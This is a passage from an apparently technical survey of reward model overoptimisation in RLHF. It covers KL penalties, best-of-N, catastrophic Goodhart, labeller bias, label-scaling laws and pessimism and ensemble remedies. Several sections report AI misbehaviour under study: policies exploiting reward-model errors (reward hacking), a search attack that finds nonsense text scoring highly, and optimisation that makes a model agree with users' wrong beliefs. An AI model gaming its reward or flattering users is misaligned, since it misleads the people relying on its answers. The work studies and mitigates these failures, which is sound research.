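The bound that Viano and colleagues quote also includes a factor of e^(4R), where R is the highest possible reward. The factor is about 55 when R = 1 and 160,000 when R = 3. When one response is much better than another, nearly every label favours it, so the labels give little information about the size of the gap.

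The fast rate for the KL penalty is partly due to an easier target. At β = 1, even the ideal policy produces the worse response A 40% of the time, so its average true reward is 0.16 lower than if it always produced B. The regret of 0.061 doesn't include this 0.16 shortfall.

### What strong optimisation does to the advantage

Raising β makes the policy behave more like one that picks the highest score. For A and B, the regret is:

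| β | Errors of 0.9 and 0.2 | Errors half as large |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.061 | 0.015 |
| 10 | 0.364 | 0.087 |
| 100 | 0.400 | 0.002 |

At β = 100, the policy trained with the full errors nearly always produces A, and its regret is 0.4. With half the errors, B has the higher score and regret is almost zero.

The bound gets weaker as β increases, because of the factor β/2 and because the coverage factor can grow exponentially. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) notes that with rewards between 0 and 1, no response can become more than e^β times as probable under the ideal policy. This limit is about 2.7 for β = 1 and about 22,000 for β = 10.

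Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, work out where the advantage ends. They study a finite table of prompts and responses, with n noisy numerical ratings of responses from the base policy. Let D be the number of prompts times the number of responses per prompt times the largest coverage ratio allowed for the ideal policy. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the lowest worst-case regret that any method can guarantee is

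- βD/n if β is below √(n/D)
- √(D/n) if β is above it

With D = 100 and n = 10,000, the change comes at β = 10. The regret is about 0.01 at β = 1 and 0.1 at β = 10, and stays at 0.1 for larger β if D doesn't change. Beyond β = 10, four times as many ratings only halve the regret, as in the linear case. A developer with more ratings can optimise harder before losing the fast rate.

Zhao and colleagues prove a similar result for preference labels. To guarantee a small regret g, the number of labels must grow at least in proportion to β/g or 1/g², whichever is smaller. For g = 0.001 and β = 10, these terms are 10,000 and 1,000,000, so the KL penalty could reduce the labels needed by a factor of 100. At β = 1,000 the two terms are equal, so the penalty no longer offers this reduction.

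The method that Ji and colleagues analyse lowers the estimated reward of responses with few ratings. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) shows that as-if optimisation can also achieve the fast rate, because the KL penalty keeps every policy that could be ideal within a bounded ratio of the base policy. However, Ji and colleagues note that this guarantee has an extra factor of e^β, so it is useful only when β is small.

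The one-in-1,000 example shows how quickly a KL penalty can stop protecting the policy. With the same reward model as before, exact training gives:

| β | Share of bad responses | True reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.1% | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 8.3% | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 75% | −1.00 | 4.55 |

From β = 0.5 to β = 1, the true reward still rises, but the regret grows ninefold. The error variance under the base policy is 0.049 at every β, but under the optimised policy it is already 3.7 at β = 1, about 76 times as large. The regret is still quadratic in the error in the sense of the theorem, but the relevant error is now on responses that the base policy hardly ever produces.

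Dandapanthula and colleagues found the same effect with a real language model. They asked Qwen3.8-27B trivia questions after the user had expressed belief in a wrong answer, and allowed it to give only that answer or the correct one. The model gave the wrong answer 3.1% of the time. They calculated that optimising it against a judge that rewards agreement with the user would raise this error rate to 37.7% at β = 4. The judge was deliberately flawed, so the result doesn't show how large such errors are in ordinary reward models. Its mistakes would seldom appear in a sample of the model's own answers, which is why Dandapanthula and colleagues propose "envelope sampling", a way of drawing responses for labelling that includes more of the rare ones.

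## In what ways is a reward model unlike a list of estimated parameters?

In the Gaussian model of the optimizer's curse, errors are independent and equally large on average. Choosing among more options then increases both disappointment and the true value of the chosen option. But Gao and colleagues found that true reward rose, peaked and then fell as they optimised harder against a reward model.

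They used a policy with 1.2 billion parameters and took the gold model's scores as true reward. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy. The gain in true reward over the base policy closely followed

best-of-N: gain = d × (g − h × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (g − h × log d)

where g and h are constants fitted separately for each method. The constant g describes the initial gain, and h describes how quickly further optimisation erodes it. With best-of-N, g = 1 and h = 0.25, for example, the gain would peak at 4 nats, or N ≈ 150, and disappear at 16 nats, or N ≈ 24 million. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted their results up to N = 60,000.

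Larger reward models had a smaller h. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the base policy than best-of-N did for the same gain, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods. Adding a KL penalty did not measurably improve true reward at a given divergence, and had an effect similar to stopping early.

More labels raised true reward and reduced overoptimisation, but g and h did not depend on the number of labels in any simple way. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many labels helped substantially, but training for four passes over the same labels instead of one did not. Larger reward models did not need substantially fewer comparisons than smaller ones to improve on near-chance performance. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might be specific to their setup, because it contradicted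 some of OpenAI's other findings.

Later work has found the same rise and fall elsewhere. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes overoptimisation in RLHF, in direct preference optimisation and in methods that select among finished responses. But in Huang and colleagues' experiments, accuracy never fell for some pairs of policy and reward model. Aouad and colleagues have since supplied the missing law for labels, in which peak true reward grows with √(log M). The law fits well from 600 comparisons upwards, which suggests that the threshold at 2,000 is not general.

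Gao and colleagues also proved that independent noise can't explain the fall if true rewards are Gaussian and the noise is either Gaussian or confined to a narrow range. They suspected that their reward models failed on responses unlike the training data. Reward models differ from the Gaussian model in several ways, one of which makes errors less harmful.

### The optimiser searches for new options

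Smith and Winkler's decision-maker has a fixed list of alternatives, which the estimates don't affect. A reward model can score any text, and its scores influence which texts it scores next. In reinforcement learning, each update to the policy makes high-scoring kinds of response more common in the next batch.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs:

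| Output | Base probability | True quality | Estimated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The reward model's correlation with true quality is 0.88 on a sample from the base policy, which would reassure someone checking it. Best-of-5 improves average quality from 0.74 to 0.84, but best-of-100 lowers it to 0.47, because output 3 is among the draws 87% of the time and is always selected when it is. The regret under best-of-100 is 0.43, compared with 0.16 for a single random output.

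A more powerful search can find responses that almost never occur in ordinary use. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used an attack called TOMPA, which trains a language model to find sequences of tokens (word fragments) that a reward model scores highly, though the resulting text can be nonsense.

Gao and colleagues found little sign that larger policies are better at finding a reward model's errors. True reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and the gap between estimated and true reward was also almost the same. But they tested only these two sizes, and they warned that their formulas might break down for models capable of deliberately manipulating a reward model.

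### Responses share errors through their features

When a company studies each project separately, each estimate has its own error. But if a reward model puts too much weight on length, it scores every long response too high, and sampling more responses does not average out the error.

Suppose each of 1,000 prompts has a short response and a long one, and the short one is better by 0.3. The error in the estimated difference has a standard deviation of 0.3. If the errors are independent across prompts, the reward model favours the wrong response on about 16% of them. If the whole error comes from the weight on length, there is a 16% chance that the model favours the wrong response on every prompt. Expected regret is 0.048 per prompt in both cases, but with the shared error the actual regret is either 0.3 or zero on all prompts. A shared error is also easier to detect, because comparing short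 and long responses to any prompt provides evidence about it.

Gao and colleagues use answer length to illustrate why true reward might fall. If longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is better without limit. The researchers had seen optimised policies write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

A simple calculation shows how this produces a peak. Suppose quality and length are independent under the base policy, and each follows a standard normal distribution around its average. True reward is quality minus half the square of length, so responses of average length are best. The reward model omits this penalty and adds a bonus of 0.5 for each unit of length. With a KL penalty at optimisation pressure β, exact training raises average quality by β and average length by β/2. The gain in true reward is then β − β²/8:

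| β | Increase in length | Gain in estimated reward | Gain in true reward | Gain from training on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.88 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 4.40 |
| 8 | 4 | 10 | 0 | 8.44 |
| 12 | 6 | 15 | −6 | 12.46 |

Because d is proportional to β in this example, the gain has the same form as Gao's formula for best-of-N. Halving the bonus would move the peak from β = 4 to β = 16. The example shows that a single shared error can cause overoptimisation even when every quantity in the base policy's responses is Gaussian. It doesn't prove that Gao's reward models failed this way, and their reinforcement learning results followed a different curve.

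### Errors common to a prompt cancel

An error that shifts the rewards of all responses to a prompt equally does no harm, because it leaves the gaps between them unchanged. Bradley–Terry probabilities depend only on the gap between two rewards, so comparisons can reveal only differences between responses to the same prompt, as Viano and colleagues point out.

Suppose a reward model scores every answer to a cooking question 3 points too high and every answer to a legal question 4 points too low. The root-mean-square error is large, about 3.5, but best-of-N picks the same answers as it would with perfect scores, and exact training with a KL penalty produces the same policy, so regret is zero. For responses A and B, whose errors were 0.9 and 0.2, only the difference of 0.7 affects the choice.

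Liu and colleagues note that comparisons identify only the combinations of weights that affect reward differences. For example, a weight on the topic of the prompt adds the same amount to the reward of both responses, so the labels provide no information about it, and an error in it can't change which response wins. A value of ε calculated from raw scores can therefore greatly overstate the danger, so it is better to subtract each prompt's average error first.

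The errors no longer cancel when a decision compares scores across prompts. If a developer uses the reward model above and sends every answer that scores below zero to a human for checking, the developer will send too many legal answers and too few cooking answers.

### Some errors are much larger than others

The Gaussian model also assumes that noise is equally large for every option. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, show that true reward can fall without this assumption, even if all the scores are Gaussian. They give right and wrong answers to a question different average scores and spreads. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, best-of-N becomes more accurate as N grows, then less accurate.

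For example, suppose half of the base policy's answers are right. Their scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while those of wrong answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The accuracy of best-of-N is:

| N | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 66% | 73% | 71% | 43% | 9% |

With few draws, the difference in averages matters most. With many, the highest score usually belongs to the group with the wider spread. Yano and colleagues estimate that the best wrong answer catches up with the best right answer at about

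N = exp((difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²))

which is e², or about 7, in this example. If right answers have the wider spread, accuracy instead approaches 100%.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes a case where the error averages zero at every level of true reward. True reward is standard normal. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when true reward is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. Responses with an estimated reward above 1 have an average true reward of 0.74. The average falls to 0.57 for estimates above 2 and to 0.32 for estimates above 4, because nearly all responses with estimates above 4 are mediocre ones with large errors.

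The main result of Kwa and colleagues concerns heavy-tailed errors, whose chance of exceeding t falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t. If estimated reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, there are policies with arbitrarily high average estimated reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from that policy.

For example, suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³ for large t. Errors above 100 then occur in one in a million responses. A policy that produces them 1% of the time raises average estimated reward by about 1.5, with a divergence of 0.08 nats. Producing errors above 10,000 in 0.01% of responses gives the same increase with a divergence of 0.0017 nats. If the errors were Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, producing errors above 100 in 1% of responses would require a divergence of about 50 nats.

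If true reward is light-tailed, such a small divergence can barely raise it, so the policy is practically no better than the base policy. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The formula for the optimal policy also fails, because the average of exp(β × estimated reward) under the base policy is infinite for every positive β.

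If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true reward, and true reward is light-tailed with no upper limit, then the optimal policy's true reward provably grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. The theorem for heavy-tailed errors doesn't require independence, but it shows only that bad policies exist, and training might not find them.

Kwa and colleagues also analyse a simpler optimisation method, which keeps every response that scores above a cutoff. If the errors are independent of true reward and have a much heavier tail than it does, average true reward returns to the base policy's level as the cutoff rises. Such errors can therefore erase the gain, but true reward ends up below its starting point only if the overrated responses are worse than average. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews similar results for specific families of distributions, in which optimisation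 stays useful if true reward has a heavier tail than the error.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat were roughly Gaussian. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, a smaller model's scores looked Gaussian, but Starling's were ambiguous. The researchers also ran an automated search for high-scoring sequences. Producing the best one 1% of the time would raise average estimated reward by only about 0.02, at a divergence of 13 nats. Light-tailed scores are evidence of light-tailed errors, but not proof, and the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts.

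They therefore attribute the fall in Gao's experiments to dependence between error and true reward, although they can't rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the open ones. The length and unequal-noise examples show two forms this dependence can take.

Zhang and colleagues agree that open reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, but they found that a strong search can change this. When they ran TOMPA against a newer reward model, using a KL penalty, high scores became more common than they would be under a Gaussian distribution. The scores from a second reward model, which they used as a check, rose and then fell.

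Replacing the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence made the second model's scores level off instead. Rényi divergence penalises large increases in a response's probability more heavily than KL does, and its order-2 version equals the logarithm of the coverage coefficient C. Best-of-N is also less exposed to heavy tails, because its C is at most N. However, the second model is also a reward model, so its scores don't show that people would prefer the responses.

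### More labels of the same kind can leave a bias

The errors in Smith and Winkler's examples average zero, so collecting more data makes them disappear. Errors in a reward model can persist if labellers make systematic mistakes. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models labellers with limited attention. In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of preferring response 1 equal r₁ − r₂. Xing replaces this with

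log-odds = default + attention × (r₁ − r₂)

A labeller's default is a habit, such as preferring a familiar format. Labellers pay less attention when the difference between the responses is harder to notice. If they split evenly, the two responses may be equally good, or one may have a serious flaw that most people miss. Fitting a reward model in the usual way gives the two responses similar rewards in both cases.

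If attention is the same for every pair and there is no default, the fitted rewards are only rescaled. Best-of-N then makes the same choices, and training with a KL penalty behaves as if β were lower. Unequal attention is more dangerous. Suppose responses A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. C's flaws are obvious next to B but hard to notice next to A, and labellers choose as follows:

| Pair | Share preferring the better response |
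|---|---|
| A and B | 60% |
| A and C | 60% |
| B and C | 88% |

The majority is right about every pair. But if each pair receives the same number of labels, the fitted reward model ranks B above A, because B's large margin over C outweighs A's small margin over B. Best-of-N then picks B whenever both are available, with a regret of 1. Adding labels in the same proportions only increases the reward model's confidence in the wrong ranking. A different mix can correct the ranking. In the small-gap version of this example, A comes first if the pair A and B receives more than twice as many labels as each of the other pairs.

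Low attention also makes labels less informative. Xing proves that the number of labels needed to tell which response is better grows with the inverse square of attention. If the gap is either 1 or −1, limiting the chance of a mistake to 5% takes at least 4 labels when attention is 1 and at least 325 when it is 0.1.

Xing tested whether any single set of scores could explain 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models. If one could, and model A beats B by one margin in log-odds and B beats C by another, then A should beat C by the sum. Departures from this rule made up 4.2% of the variation in the votes, against an average of 2.5% expected by chance (p = 0.008). The departures were small and could also have come from pooling different people and prompts. They were weaker when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side.

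A reward model can fit its labels well even when the labels are biased. If labellers habitually add 0.5 to the score of any response that sounds confident, their choices still exactly follow the choice rule the model assumes. With enough labels, the model predicts those choices perfectly, yet it ranks a response that sounds confident above one that doesn't but is truly better by 0.3.

Bias can also come from the reward model's inputs. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies cases where the right reward depends on something hidden, such as a user's intent. Two users may send the same message but need different answers. The learner estimates the hidden state with a model fitted to earlier interactions, then fits rewards using that estimate.

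Zolnouri and Cayci bound the resulting error by a sum of three parts. The first comes from the limited number of comparisons and vanishes as that number grows. The second comes from mistakes in the model of the hidden state, and the third from the regularisation that keeps the fit stable. More comparisons alone don't remove the second part, but a better model of the hidden state, fitted to more interactions, can reduce it.

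A fixed error limits how much more labels can help. For example, suppose the squared reward error is 100/M + 0.01, where M is the number of labels. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 labels reduces the error from 0.02 to 0.011, and no number of labels brings it below 0.01.

### When a reward model is an ordinary list of parameters

The classical results do apply when the features are fixed, true reward is a weighted sum of them, and people choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula. The weights are then an ordinary list of parameters, fitted by logistic regression. With enough informative labels, the errors in the weights are approximately Gaussian, and standard formulas give their sizes and correlations. For a given mix of pairs, the errors shrink in proportion to 1/√M.

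These formulas also give the uncertainty about responses that nobody has labelled. Suppose the standard errors are 0.1 for the weight on accuracy and 0.02 for the weight on length, and the two errors are independent. For two responses that differ by 1 in accuracy and 3 in length, the standard error of the estimated reward difference is √(0.1² + (3 × 0.02)²), or 0.117. If the estimated difference is 0.2 and there is no other prior information, the formula for the value of perfect information gives an expected regret of about 0.002.

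Searching for new responses is much less dangerous in this case. If the features are bounded, a limit on the errors in the weights also limits the error on every possible response, so the errors can't have heavy tails. As the weights converge to their true values, the largest possible error goes to zero.

Acting on weights estimated from a limited number of labels can still go wrong. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao that the weights converge, but a policy trained on them as if they were exact can fail, whereas a cautious version succeeds if coverage is adequate. If only one labelled pair in 100 differs in some feature, the standard error of its weight is about ten times as large as if every pair differed in it by the same amount. A policy that increases this feature relies on the least certain weight. But developers could calculate this risk from the labelled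 pairs before any optimisation.

Developers usually train the whole network, so the features change along with the weights. The true reward also may not be a weighted sum of the features. Standard errors calculated assuming fixed features and a correct model can therefore be far too small for the responses that optimisation favours.

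## How hard should one optimise with the labels in hand?

A developer who has paid for M labels must still choose how hard to optimise against the resulting reward model by setting N, the pressure β or the KL budget K. Aouad and colleagues derived a limit on true reward that depends on both M and K, which suggests how large a KL budget a given number of labels can support.

### A ceiling set by the labels and the KL budget

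Their model has a large pool of possible responses, whose true rewards are independent Gaussian draws with standard deviation σ. Each response suits a new prompt with probability p, and the policy must pick one that does. The labels compare M pairs from the pool, and whoever chooses the pairs knows neither the rewards nor the coming prompt. The base policy also knows nothing about rewards, so it gets an average one. For any policy that uses the labels and stays within K nats of the base policy,

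gain in true reward ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here p measures how far labels carry over between prompts. If p = 1, every labelled response is a candidate answer to every prompt. If p = 0.01, only one in 100 labelled responses is a candidate answer to a given prompt.

The proof derives the two limits separately. The limit from K uses a standard inequality: if a policy is K nats from the base policy, its average of any quantity f is at most K plus the logarithm of the base policy's average of exp(f). Let f be t times the amount by which a response's reward exceeds the mean. For Gaussian rewards that logarithm is t²σ²/2, and dividing by t gives

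gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

This holds for every positive t. The right side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The number of labels M limits the gain because M labels involve at most 2M responses and carry no information about the others. Picking an unlabelled response therefore gains nothing on average, so any gain must come from labelled responses that suit the prompt, and there are at most 2pM of these on average. The policy can't do better than the best of them, which is on average at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) above the mean. This limit would hold even if every label revealed the exact true rewards of both responses, so it rises slowly with M because the best of many Gaussian draws improves slowly as draws are added, not because labels are noisy.

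With σ = 1 and a KL budget large enough not to matter, the ceiling is:

| M | p = 1 | p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| 300,000 | 5.2 | 4.2 |

With p = 1, going from 600 labels to 300,000 raises the ceiling by 37%. Doubling the 600-label ceiling would take about a trillion labels.

The two limits are equal when K = log(1 + 2pM). With p = 1, K is 7.1 nats for 600 labels and 13.3 for 300,000. Doubling the number of labels justifies only about 0.7 nats more. For best-of-N, K is roughly log N − 1, so N can grow in proportion to M.

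Aouad and colleagues also show how to get close to the ceiling. A developer can take about √(2M) responses, compare every pair, and rank them. For each prompt, the policy samples at most e^K suitable responses from this group and picks the highest-ranked. With 300,000 noiseless labels, p = 1 and an ample KL budget, the developer can rank 774 responses, the best of which is worth 3.2 on average, against a ceiling of 5.2. As M grows, the ratio of the ceiling to this value approaches √2. With noisy labels, the developer ranks responses by the share of comparisons they win, and the loss from noise disappears as M grows.

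In this part of the proof, the estimated reward is the posterior mean, so expected disappointment is zero. A larger budget therefore never lowers true reward in this model, but beyond a certain point it stops helping. The theorem bounds the gain from optimisation but doesn't show where true reward starts to fall. Developers usually fit reward models by maximum likelihood, which doesn't guarantee that a larger budget is harmless, so a policy that uses the whole budget of log(1 + 2pM) may be well past the point where true reward peaks.

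Independence of rewards is also a strong assumption, because responses share features. If true reward were a weighted sum of ten known features, a few thousand well-chosen labels could be enough to estimate the weights accurately, and the KL budget would then be the main limit. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether the ceiling describes real reward models.

### How well the law fits

In the experiment, the 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled 300 pairs of responses for each of up to 1,000 prompts. Aouad and colleagues increased M by adding prompts, so they were testing how well labels carry over to new ones. They evaluated each reward model on 128 other prompts with 8,192 responses each, and recorded the highest average true reward at any N. They then fitted several formulas to the results for ten reward models with 0.6 billion parameters. R² is the share of the variation that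 a formula explains:

| Peak true reward grows with | R² |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The results clearly rule out growth as fast as √M, and they were similar with larger reward models, with noisy labels, and with exact reweighting of the base policy instead of best-of-N. But they barely distinguish √(log M) from log M. With noisy labels and the smallest reward model, log M fits slightly better, while statistical tests favoured √(log M) for the 1.7 and 4 billion parameter reward models with noiseless labels.

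The two formulas are hard to tell apart because log M only doubles over the whole range, from 6.4 to 12.6, and a square root is nearly a straight line over such a short interval. But going from 300,000 labels to 30 million would add 59% of the improvement seen so far if √(log M) is right, and 74% if log M is right.

The law fits even though the gold model's scores were not Gaussian on the four prompts the researchers checked, so the Gaussian assumption may not be essential. However, the labels came from a model rather than people, and the largest N corresponds to only 8 nats. The fits also concern the height of the peak, not the N at which it occurs, so the advice to let K grow with log M rests mainly on the theory.

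The theorem and the experiment are also limited to pairs chosen without regard to reward. Neither covers the case where a developer uses an existing rough reward model to pick pairs that are likely to include good responses.

### Does reward grow with the square root of K?

Until the labels become the limit, the ceiling grows with √K, as true reward did early in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, dispute that this is the right law. They prove that if a policy exactly maximises a reward minus the KL penalty, then

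gain in that reward = (1/β) × (KL of optimised from base + KL of base from optimised)

The sum in brackets is the Jeffreys divergence. The result follows from the exact form of the optimised policy: the logarithm of the ratio of each response's probability under the optimised policy to that under the base policy is β times its reward, minus a constant. Averaging this logarithm over the optimised policy gives the first divergence, and averaging it over the base policy gives the negative of the second. Subtracting the second average from the first cancels the constant, so the sum of the two divergences equals β times the gain in reward.

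This requires no assumption about the distribution of rewards. In the earlier example with two responses, the rare one scores 2 points higher, and its probability rises from 10% to 45% at β = 1. The gain is 0.70, which is the sum of the two divergences, 0.41 and 0.29.

If rewards are Gaussian under the base policy, each divergence equals β²σ²/2. The formula then gives a gain of βσ², which equals σ√(2K), so the two papers agree in this case. With other distributions, the growth can differ. In the two-response example, the gain rises from 0.70 at 0.41 nats to 1.52 at 1.58 nats, slightly faster than √K. It reaches its maximum of 1.8 at 2.3 nats, when the policy always gives the better response. Monteiro Paes and colleagues are therefore right that √K is not a general law, but they haven't refuted it for Gaussian rewards.

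Their theorem also addresses a different question, because it takes the reward as given and does not involve M. In practice, it can be used to forecast the gain at any β before training. About 1,000 responses per prompt from the base policy are usually enough, though strong optimisation needs more. The forecast is of the gain in the reward model's own score. Forecasting the gain in true reward would also require the true rewards of those responses.

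They compared best-of-N with PPO and GRPO, two common reinforcement learning algorithms, on summarising Reddit posts and answering harmful requests safely. Best-of-N came close to the theoretical limit at every KL divergence, while both reinforcement learning algorithms stayed far below it. A KL budget chosen for best-of-N is therefore a poor guide to how far a policy should move in reinforcement learning.

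### Shrinking every reward

In Aouad's model, the labels limit the true reward that any policy can achieve. Using them cautiously can't raise that limit, but it may keep true reward from falling below it.

The simplest form of caution is to shrink every estimated reward by the same factor. In best-of-N this doesn't change which response is chosen. With a KL penalty it does change the policy, because halving every reward is the same as doubling β. With a fixed KL budget, shrinkage again has no effect, because the budget determines how far the policy moves.

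Suppose true rewards and reward errors are independent and Gaussian, each with a standard deviation of 1. At β = 2, where the penalty is half the KL divergence, exact training gives:

| Training on | Gain in true reward | KL divergence | Gain minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated rewards | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Estimated rewards, halved | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| True rewards | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Training on the unshrunken estimates gains as much true reward as training on the true rewards, but half of the divergence comes from fitting errors in the estimates, and the divergence penalty cancels the entire gain. Halving the estimates is the best correction here because the shrinkage factor σ²/(σ² + τ²) is one half. If four times as many labels reduced the error variance to 0.25, the factor would be 0.8, and the developer should optimise harder, with an effective pressure of 1.6 instead of 1.

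This correction can't change which responses the reward model scores highest. In the example with a mistaken bonus for length, training at β = 8 gained no true reward. Halving the rewards brings the gain back to its peak of 2, but training on true rewards at β = 8 would have gained 8.44.

### Penalising uncertain responses

A developer can do better by being more cautious about some responses than others. In reinforcement learning, pessimism means judging each option by a low but plausible estimate of its value. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) assumes that true reward is a weighted sum of d known features. It shows that, for any number of labels M, there are cases where picking the response with the highest maximum-likelihood estimate of reward leads to an average regret of at least 0.1. In the same setting,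 a pessimistic policy has a regret of about √(d/M), provided that the labels cover the features of good responses.

The usual fit can fail when a response has few labels. Suppose response A's true reward is 1 higher than that of B and of C, and labellers compare A with B thousands of times but with C only once. C has a 27% chance of winning that comparison, and if it wins, the fit gives C the highest reward the method allows. Choosing the response with the top score therefore has an expected regret of about 0.27, and further comparisons of A with B don't reduce it. A pessimistic rule would choose A, because one label is also consistent with a very low reward for C. However, it would still choose A if C were really the best response.

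The usual method for best-of-N is to subtract a multiple of each score's standard error and pick the highest result. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) derives such a lower confidence bound for reward models. In the running example, A and B have estimated rewards of 2.1 and 1.8. If their standard errors are 1 and 0.5, subtracting one standard error leaves 1.1 and 1.3, so best-of-2 picks B instead of A, and B is truly better.

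Shrinking the estimates to their posterior means also led to B in that case, and with the right prior no rule has a higher average payoff. An additional penalty for uncertainty can therefore only lower the average payoff. The penalty makes sense when the prior is unreliable or when a worst-case guarantee matters more than the average.

### Changing the penalty on the policy

Huang and colleagues apply pessimism without estimating any score's uncertainty. Their algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, replaces the KL penalty with one based on the coverage coefficient C. Let α be the strength of this penalty. The ideal policy then multiplies each response's base probability by

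weight = max(0, (estimated reward − threshold)/α)

The weight grows in a straight line with the estimated reward, whereas with a KL penalty it grows exponentially. The algorithm approximates this policy in three steps:

1. It draws N responses from the base policy, scores them, and finds the threshold at which their average weight is 1.
2. It goes through a set of responses in random order and accepts each with probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight.
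3. It returns the first response accepted, or a random one if it accepts none.

Apart from a constant factor, and once N is large enough, its regret is at most

√C × ε + α × C + ε²/α

where C is the coverage coefficient of the policy used for comparison. Setting α = ε/√C makes all three terms equal, and the bound then matches the lower limit for all methods, which neither best-of-N nor a KL penalty can always reach, however well tuned. The developer needs to know ε and C to set α this way, but once α is fixed, the guarantee holds however many more responses the algorithm draws.

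In the earlier example, one in 1,000 responses has a true reward of −2 and an estimated reward of 5. The ideal policy gives:

| α | Share of bad responses | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 4.1% | 1.69 |
| 0.01 | 29% | 1.34 |

With a KL penalty, true reward peaks at only about 0.75. Best-of-N reaches 2.09 near N = 80, which is higher than the new algorithm reaches at any α, but falls to −0.07 at N = 1,000. Here the new algorithm mainly protects against drawing too many responses. At α = 0.1, it needs about 41 draws on average to accept one.

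The experiments fit this description. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to the base policy, Phi-3-Mini, with InferenceTimePessimism first and best-of-8,192 second:

| Task | Smallest reward model | Gemma-based | Llama-based | Largest reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 0.9 / −5.6 | 5.6 / 4.1 | 12.0 / 12.1 | 12.4 / 13.1 |
| College-level questions | −0.7 / −5.6 | 14.3 / 7.6 | 24.5 / 25.4 | 21.1 / 16.2 |
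| Harder mathematics | 3.4 / 3.3 | 18.4 / 15.4 | 41.5 / 41.7 | 26.7 / 21.7 |

The new algorithm helped most clearly with the smallest reward model on school mathematics, where best-of-N did harm. Many of the other differences could be due to chance. The comparison also favours the new algorithm, because Huang and colleagues report the best α for each case but keep N fixed at 8,192.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, object that this penalty treats all unusual responses alike, including good ones. They instead penalise each response separately. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses from the base policy. The network's errors are larger on unusual responses, so they subtract a multiple of the error from each score. This requires prompts but no labels, and at inference it adds about as much computation as scoring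 the responses.

They trained the small network only on school mathematics, then used it with a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model on three sets of questions. The accuracy of best-of-512 was:

| Selection by | School mathematics | Harder mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

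On the last two sets, ignoring the reward model and picking the most ordinary response worked best. A penalty can make a bad reward model less harmful but can't make it informative. The penalty also measures only how unusual a response is, so it will miss an error that affects ordinary responses.

### Ensembles

Another way to estimate uncertainty is to train several reward models and see where they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five on the same labels, changing only the random starting values of the final layer and the order of the data. To combine the five scores, they took the average, the lowest, or the average minus a multiple of their variance.

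They tested best-of-12,500 with a gold model as the source of true reward. The ensembles improved the final true reward by up to about 30% over single reward models, and by up to about 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With wrong labels, the plain average still led to overoptimisation, but the other two methods didn't. In reinforcement learning, the two cautious methods prevented overoptimisation only with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance. Ensembles also helped at every dataset size, so their benefit added to that of more labels.

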